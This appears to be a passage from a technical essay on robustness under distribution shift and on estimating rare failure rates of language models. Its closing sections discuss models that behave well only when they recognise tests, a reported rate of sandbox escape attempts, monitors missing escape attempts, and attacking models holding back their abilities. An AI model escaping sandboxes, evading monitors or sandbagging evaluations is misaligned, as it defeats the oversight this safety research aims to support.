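When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings with data from the test environment, invariant risk minimisation averaged 69.2 percent accuracy over seven collections, compared with 68.9 for ordinary training. This lead came entirely from the coloured digits, where it scored 70.2 percent and ordinary training scored 58.5. On the other six collections, ordinary training did better, averaging 70.7 percent to 69.0.

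Even "ordinary" training relied on assumptions here. Except for the digits, the program randomly cropped and flipped the training images, changed their colours and turned some of them grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe this as removing features, since a system that sees the same object in many colours can't rely on colour. These changes also amount to adding environments to the training set by hand. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz claim only that large improvements over ordinary training proved hard to get on these collections, not that other methods can never beat it.

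Many of their collections are artificial, because someone who wanted to classify cartoons would normally collect cartoons. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) therefore gathered ten collections in *WILDS* with shifts that occur in real applications. The camera-trap and molecule data used to test quantile risk minimisation came from *WILDS*. The next table shows the one collection where the test contains only groups from training, and the five where every test environment is new. The measure differs between rows, but higher is always better.

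| Task | Test environments | Ordinary | Group DRO | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic online comments | seen in training | 56.0 | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| Animals in camera traps | new cameras | 31.0 | 23.9 | 15.1 |
| Tumours in tissue | new hospital | 70.3 | 68.4 | 64.2 |
| Genetic changes in cells | new batches | 29.9 | 23.0 | 8.2 |
| Activity of molecules | new structures | 27.2 | 22.4 | 15.6 |
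| Heads of wheat | new fields | 51.2 | 47.9 | not tested |

Group DRO beat ordinary training by 14 points on the task where it had seen the test groups, and did worse on all five others. Its loss on the hospital task is well within the variation between runs, but its losses on the camera, cell and molecule tasks are not. One plausible reason is that the hardest training environment may be hard for reasons that don't recur, such as a faulty camera. Concentrating on that camera then makes the model learn less about what the other cameras have in common with the new ones.

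Models did worse in the new environments partly because they hadn't been trained on them. When Koh and colleagues included some of the test batches of cells in training, ordinary training reached 39.8 percent accuracy instead of 29.9. But they chose datasets in which the shift greatly reduced performance and left out others in which it did not, including driving scenes from different places, so these results don't show how often a new environment causes a large drop.

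The choice of training environments can matter more than the choice of method. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a test on coloured digits where the link between colour and label is reversed in the worst environment. Adding a training environment with the usual link left every method's worst-case accuracy far from the median, while adding one with a reversed link brought the two much closer. However, a designer has to know that the link can reverse before choosing to add such an environment.

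### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Results from recent studies mostly match DomainBed's. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested methods for guessing what a phone's owner is doing from the phone's sensors. No specialised objective significantly beat ordinary training, and several did significantly worse in one of the two test settings. The best method was a refined form of ordinary training, but its gain of 0.8 points was not statistically significant.

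Large gains can also shrink when someone else repeats the experiment. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists a reported accuracy of 56.4 percent for one method on camera-trap photographs, compared with 46.1 percent for ordinary training in a standard benchmark. In the paper's own runs, the two methods scored 50.3 and 49.0 percent, so the lead fell from more than 10 points to 1.3.

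The largest of these studies is more favourable to specialised methods than its summary suggests. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They describe the gains over ordinary training as marginal, but three of the eight specialised methods had a higher average than ordinary training in all ten comparisons that used several training environments. One of the three, MOOSA, led by between 1 and 8 points.

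Dong and colleagues also trained a system directly on the test environment, which shows roughly what was achievable. This makes it possible to calculate how much of the gap a method closes:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{ordinary}}}{A_{\text{direct}} - A_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy in the test environment.

| Task | Ordinary | MOOSA | Trained on the test environment | Share closed |
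|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in new kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8 | 63.8 | 71.1 | 35% |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoon figures (video and sound) | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 | 8% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 | 28% |
| Sentiment in video clips | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 | 10% |

The 8-point gain in finding motor faults is more than marginal, but most of the gap remains in every task. MOOSA also trains on additional puzzles, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another, and doesn't minimise a worst case. Its results therefore suggest that better features can help in new environments, but don't show that worst-case training does. It is also hard to know in advance which method will work, since the best one for video and sound in the kitchens came last for the motors, behind ordinary training.

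In some recent tests, it is unclear whether the environment is new. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that describing each environment in words, such as "a pencil sketch", usually helped a system recognise objects in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but the improvement was marginal for the largest image models. Those models may well have been trained on plenty of sketches beforehand. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises DomainBed's rules for not dealing with this problem, because a network already trained on a large collection of images may carry information about the supposedly hidden environment.

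### When the set doesn't suit the task

A badly chosen set can also make a system worse at its ordinary work. Suppose a designer wants a program that reads digits to be robust to every rotation. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so the set contains identical images with different right answers, and the program can't be right about every rotation of both digits. If the two digits are equally common, its worst-case error on them is at least one half, and it can do no better than to call them all 6 or all 9. If it didn't have to be robust to rotation, it could have read both correctly whenever they were upright.

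*Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) cites three studies in which robustness to an unsuitable type of change reduced accuracy. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives figures for a leading system with guaranteed robustness to small changes. The system recognised 84 percent of unchanged photographs in a large standard collection, compared with 91 percent for the best ordinary system. The guarantee covered 77.8 percent of the photographs for very small changes, but only 54.6 percent for changes three times as large, which were still invisible to people. The essay also cites evidence that protecting a system against small changes to pixels weakens its protection against rotations and shifts. Putting every type of change into one large set may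 therefore reduce accuracy or weaken protection against some of them.

### Learning the set from attacks

Training examples alone are generally not enough for a designer to learn which changes an opponent can make. Suppose a classifier measures an animal's horns and answers "cow" above some threshold. In training, cows have horns of 10 centimetres and other animals have none. An opponent can either attach up to 7 centimetres of false horn or saw up to 7 centimetres off, but the designer doesn't know which. The threshold has to lie between 7 and 10 centimetres to withstand false horns, but between 0 and 3 to withstand sawing. The training examples are the same in both cases, so the designer can't tell from them which threshold is right.

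Lechner and colleagues show that the problem becomes easier if each possible set contains the next smaller one. Suppose the opponent can change the length in either direction by an unknown amount. The learner can look for the largest change at which some threshold still gets every training example right. Here the largest change is just under 5 centimetres, with a threshold of 5, and this threshold also works for every smaller change. With enough examples, the method works for a wide range of classifiers if some candidate makes no mistakes under the true set. Without that condition, examples alone are again not enough.

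Another remedy is to let the classifier decline to answer. If it answers only when the horns measure almost exactly 0 or 10 centimetres, neither the false horns nor the saw can make it answer wrongly. This helps if refusing to answer about an altered animal does no harm.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, make no assumption about the set but give the learner access to a perfect attacker. For any classifier and any example, the attacker either finds a change that causes a wrong answer or confirms that there is none. Their simplest algorithm works like this:

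1. Start with a learner that takes one example at a time and updates its classifier after each mistake.
2. Go through the training examples and ask the attacker to find a harmful change to each one.
3. If the attacker finds one, give the changed example to the learner with its correct label.
4. Stop when the attacker fails on every training example in a complete pass.

The algorithm must stop if the number of mistakes the learner can make is limited. Suppose there are 1,024 possible thresholds, one of which is right under every attack. A learner that always goes with the majority of the thresholds not yet ruled out makes at most ten mistakes, because each mistake rules out at least half of those remaining. A real opponent who attacks the system in use can also succeed at most ten times, whatever changes are possible, as long as the learner finds out about each successful attack and the correct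 answer.

Montasser and colleagues prove that a class of classifiers is learnable in this way for every unknown set if and only if some learner has a finite limit on its mistakes. There is no such limit for thresholds that can be any real number. Lechner and colleagues avoid this restriction for many classes, including thresholds, by assuming both nested sets and a perfect attacker.

The perfect attacker is a very strong assumption. Montasser and colleagues point out that programming one requires knowing the set, and that even for simple sets it would generally take too much computation. With an imperfect attacker, their guarantee of few errors covers only future attacks by the same attacker, and only if it doesn't adapt. The designer's choice of attacker then limits the guarantee in much the same way as the choice of set did.

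### Language models

A language model accepts any string of text, so it's hard to define a set of small changes to its input. Adding the word "not" reverses the meaning of a request, and two requests with no words in common may mean the same thing. If the model can also read web pages, send messages or run programs, its environment includes whatever other people have put on those pages and the results of its own actions.

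Experiments with text have given results similar to those with images. When the test groups were the same as the training groups, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 12 points on sentence pairs and 14 points on online comments. It did slightly worse than ordinary training on two other text collections from *WILDS*. On product reviews by new reviewers, its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was 53.3 percent, compared with 53.8 for ordinary training, and its accuracy at completing code from new repositories was 65.9 percent, compared with 67.9. The models in these experiments were small by current standards.

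Direct attacks are a harder test. The essay from FAR.AI cites a 2022 study by Ziegler and colleagues in which people could still exploit language models after a lot of adversarial training. Models and training methods have changed a great deal since then, so the study doesn't show how much protection would carry over today. The essay also describes an attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human and learned by playing against itself. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14 percent of the computing power used for KataGo, and it won 97 percent of its games against a superhuman version. The attack also worked on two other strong Go programs. KataGo's skill against one family of opponents had not protected it against another, even though the aim of the game is to beat any opponent.

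According to the essay, more capable systems are often more robust. For example, image classifiers are harder to fool if they are first trained on a large general collection of images. Developers of language models could similarly train on a wider range of situations and hope that the model learns something general, such as honesty. But "be honest" and "be honest when somebody can check" lead to the same behaviour in every situation that somebody checks. An unusual test may also look artificial, and a model that recognises it as a test may behave well only for that reason.

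### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would start with many families of inputs, such as languages, file formats, tools and ways of misleading a model. Researchers would randomly assign some families to training and hide the rest. They would use the same data and computing power to train one model in the ordinary way and another for worst-case performance across the training families, then compare the two on the hidden families.

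The earlier studies suggest several precautions:

- The researchers choose all settings without using the hidden families, because peeking at the test environment made invariant risk minimisation look better than ordinary training.
- They keep the hidden families out of everything the models learn from, including the first stage of training on general text. For large models this is the most expensive condition, since it means training from scratch.
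- They train a third model on the hidden families as well, to measure what share of the gap worst-case training closes.
- For deliberate attacks, they let the attackers adapt to the finished models.
- They use tests that the models can't easily tell from ordinary use.

If worst-case training closed most of the gap in nearly all the hidden families, that would be strong evidence that robustness carries over. If it closed almost none of the gap, as in the five *WILDS* tasks with new environments, designers would have to keep adding families by hand. If the result varied from family to family, it would be useful to know which training families help with which hidden ones.

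As with quantile risk minimisation, the number of hidden families matters more than the number of examples in each. The answer would apply only to families like those on the list. Somebody had to think of each family to hide it, so the experiment can't directly test families that nobody has thought of.

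## How rare can a failure be shown to be?

Even when researchers can sample from the right inputs, a failure may be too rare to appear in their tests. Views on robustness also differ on how much this matters. Quantile risk minimisation accepts failures that are rare enough, while Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids any action that would be ruinous under some plausible model.

Accepting rare failures is easy to defend when the mistakes are ordinary, since a chatbot that gives one bad recipe in a million answers is a good chatbot. But if a single failure could do irreparable damage, we should care about the chance that one ever happens, which grows with every use. So it matters how often people use the system and how low a failure rate its makers can demonstrate.

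### Counting clean trials

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. The chance that all of them go well is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean record, the 95 percent upper limit on $p$ is the value at which such a record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The scenario approach gives the same formula for a design with one adjustable number. A thousand trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. Showing that it is below one in a billion takes three billion trials if none fails, or about 4.7 billion if one does.

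OpenAI reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and CTV News quoted the company in August 2026 as saying it had passed one billion active users. These figures count people, not requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of requests to language models at billions a day, so one billion a day is a reasonable round figure for a popular system.

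| Failure rate per request | Expected failures a day | Expected failures a year | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 36.5 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 365,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 365 | 3 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.001 | 0.365 | 3 trillion |

Even at a failure rate of one in a trillion, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 31 percent. To keep the chance of any failure in $N$ uses below 1 percent, the failure rate has to be below about $0.01/N$, and showing this takes $300N$ trials without a failure.

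A developer could instead release the system to a few people first and expand as long as nothing goes wrong. This works for failures that people can notice and repair. But after $N$ uses without a failure, the upper limit on the expected number of failures in the next $N$ uses is still three, and the first may be catastrophic. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 launches at OpenAI before he quit, similarly argued that finding problems after release "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

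The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that the tester recognises every failure. If a grading program catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to $6/n$. A million trials made up of 1,000 prompts repeated 1,000 times each cover only 1,000 prompts. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists faulty judgement of failures and dependence between trials among the uncertainties in assessing a language model.

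Failures in use may depend on one another too. At a billion uses a day, a failure rate of one in a billion could mean one failure a day. But if many copies of a model react to the same situation in the same way, it could instead mean a thousand failures at once every thousand days.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, look for ways to estimate a probability far below $1/n$ from only $n$ runs of a model. One is importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes failures common, then weights each failure by how likely its input was under the original distribution $p$:

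$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{failure on } x\}\right]$$

Suppose one request in a million contains a certain code word, and the model fails on 30 percent of those requests. The tester puts the code word into half of her 1,000 test requests. About 150 of them fail, and she gives each failure a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million. The estimate is 150 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or three in ten million, which is correct. Ordinary sampling would take over three million requests on average to find one failure.

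This works because she suspected the right code word. If the model also fails on another word that remains rare in her test, she will probably miss those failures, and her estimate will be too low. Wu and Hilton's methods search for suitable inputs automatically by calculating which changes to the text would most increase the model's tendency to produce the target output.

Their alternative, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability of a failure without finding an input that causes one. The best version records the model's internal activations just before it produces its output, and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so $n$ runs provide $n^2$ artificial records. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target output. If a failure requires an unusual first part and an unusual second part, each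 with a probability of one in 10,000, the method can put their joint probability at one in 100 million even if they never occurred together in a run. But it treats the two parts as independent, and uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

Wu and Hilton tested this on three small language models with one, two and four layers. A target was a single token, meaning a word or a piece of one, and the models always chose their most likely token. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions. They picked 256 target tokens per case with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each method the equivalent of only 65,536 runs. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, the score was

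$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, so it penalizes underestimating the risk more than overestimating it.

Both versions of importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation. All the methods did better than ordinary sampling, though the simplest did only barely. Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation promising because searching for failing inputs can be hopeless. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but treating the codes as random gives a good estimate of that code's probability.

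Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a flaw in the scoring. Importance sampling often gave the rarest outputs an estimate of zero, for which the loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a tester in a real application wouldn't have those probabilities.

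Parulekar and Liu replace the loss with one that stays finite, and add a method based on splitting a rare event into steps:

$$\Pr(A_k) = \Pr(A_1)\,\Pr(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots\Pr(A_k \mid A_{k-1})$$

Each event $A_j$ is closer to failure than the one before. If each of nine steps has a probability of one in ten given the step before, the final event has a probability of one in a billion, and a tester can estimate one in ten from a modest sample. The newer method beat the best version of activation extrapolation on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally. If underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation could win because it tends to overestimate. This bias happens to be cautious, but the estimates are not proven upper limits.

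### From single tokens to whole answers

A single forbidden token is easy to filter out, and the failures people worry about usually involve a whole answer or a series of actions. Angell and colleagues therefore estimate how likely a model is to answer a given request harmfully. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests.

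One method reduces the number of answers that must be sampled by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which makes an unsafe version of the model. It samples answers from the unsafe version and weights them by how likely the original model was to give them. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would most likely find no harmful answers. Overall, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It requires access to the model's parameters, and its estimates depend on weighting the answers correctly and on a model correctly judging which ones are harmful.

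A low estimated probability of failure on one request is weak evidence that similar requests are safe. Another model, Phi-4, had an estimated five-in-a-trillion chance of answering one request harmfully. An innocent paraphrase raised the estimate to 1.5 in a thousand, about 300 million times as high. Angell and colleagues couldn't check the lower estimate by counting failures, because their comparison used only 10,000 samples per request.

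Other recent methods also need fewer samples, but mostly at higher failure rates or under artificial conditions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns where a model tends to fail and samples more heavily there. It reports relative standard errors of about 1 percent at failure rates of 0.1 to 0.01 percent. Ordinary sampling would take about 100 million trials to be that precise at the 0.01 percent rate. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply the splitting formula to prompts, using as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals. Their prompts come from a distribution built with a second language model, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in use.

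Finding realistic examples of rare behaviour is also hard. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), no earlier training method beat a simple baseline that samples until the behaviour turns up and then trains a copy of the model on those examples. When the behaviour is too rare to turn up, the baseline has no examples to train on.

### Extrapolating to deployment scale

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small sample to predict the worst request in a much larger one. They first estimate, for each request, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one request in $n$ exceeds, so that $Q(1000)$ is roughly the highest probability to expect among 1,000 requests. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large $n$

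$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. Taking logarithms again turns this into a straight line, which Jones and colleagues fit to the ten riskiest requests in the sample.

Suppose $Q(100)$ is one in a million and $Q(1000)$ is one in 10,000. As powers of ten, these are $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 requests fails with a probability of about 0.2 percent, the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7 percent and the riskiest of a million about 6.5 percent. A developer who saw no failure probability above one in 10,000 among 1,000 requests would therefore have reason to expect that a million requests would include one that fails about one time in 15.

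Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful answer as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer. They predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler bell-curve method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

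They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer among $n$ requests with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This can be high even if every $p_i$ is low. With samples of 1,000 requests, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20.

Jones and colleagues' largest test covered three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 requests to a billion covers six. They think the line would continue, but they didn't test this, and they assume later requests come from the same distribution as the sample. The line can only continue a pattern that the ten riskiest requests already show, and a model that behaves well until a certain date and then fails would show no such pattern beforehand.

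### Tests that look like tests

All these methods need inputs that resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to get them by replaying old conversations. The researchers take real conversations up to a user's message, have the new model write the next answer, and measure how often it misbehaves. After release, they repeat the measurement on real traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

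For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84 percent of the time. On the subset where they could be compared with forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts, they were right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the replayed conversations didn't predict rates better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model.

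The worst forecast, for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the replay and the real environment, such as tools that behave differently. They estimate that a perfect copy of the environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. Such a copy is hardest to build for agents that use files and network services, and these agents also have the most opportunity to do damage.

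Williams and colleagues set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003 percent of answers. In a billion daily answers, a behaviour just below that threshold would occur about 30,000 times.

Models sometimes behave differently when they infer that they are being tested, and replaying conversations does reduce this problem. Williams and colleagues found that models labelled ordinary safety tests as tests far more often than replayed conversations, which they labelled as tests about as often as real use. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Then only a tenth of the clean trials are informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from $3/n$ to $30/n$, even if the remaining tests are representative. If the model misbehaves only when it is sure that the situation is real, no number of clean tests can establish an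 upper limit.

For such a model, Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution of test inputs wide enough to give every situation in real use at least some small probability. Testers could then use an estimator that doesn't depend on finding failures to check whether the chance of catastrophe is above zero. But as with guarantees weighted by simplicity, even if the estimate is tiny, the model could still always fail in a situation whose probability is smaller than the estimate.

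### What safety cases claim

Developers have begun to organise such evidence into safety cases, a practice that comes from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September 2026 that called safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company admitted that it would be difficult to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress. They cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi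 wasn't sure that following the guidelines in full would be enough, but thought it would greatly improve on current practice.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and has access to. A judgment that they are sufficient is a much weaker claim than a failure rate of one in a billion. OpenAI also writes that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so during training it relies heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach.

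Several layers of protection could in principle justify claiming a very low failure rate without billions of trials. Suppose a model tries to escape in at most one run in 10,000, the monitor misses at most one attempt in 1,000, and the sandbox fails against at most one missed attempt in 100. Multiplying these rates gives at most one escape in a billion runs. Seeing no failures in 30,000, 3,000 and 300 trials, respectively, would support each rate with 95 percent confidence, and all three together with at least 85 percent.

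This is the splitting formula again, so the second and third figures must come from cases where the earlier layers have already failed. A monitor's record on harmless runs and a sandbox's record against a model that isn't trying to get out are irrelevant. If real attempts are cleverer than those in the test and the monitor misses half of them, the overall rate rises from one in a billion to one in two million. The first figure may also be too low. Asianet Newsable reports Anthropic as saying that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 percent of test runs, although those tests may have been more tempting than ordinary work.

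The most relevant evidence therefore comes from deliberate attacks. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break out of their sandboxes or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. To support a numerical failure rate, a safety case would also have to report how many serious attempts the teams made, how many the monitors missed, and whether the attacking models used their full abilities. A model that held back would make every layer of defense look stronger than it is, and more trials with the same model wouldn't correct the error.
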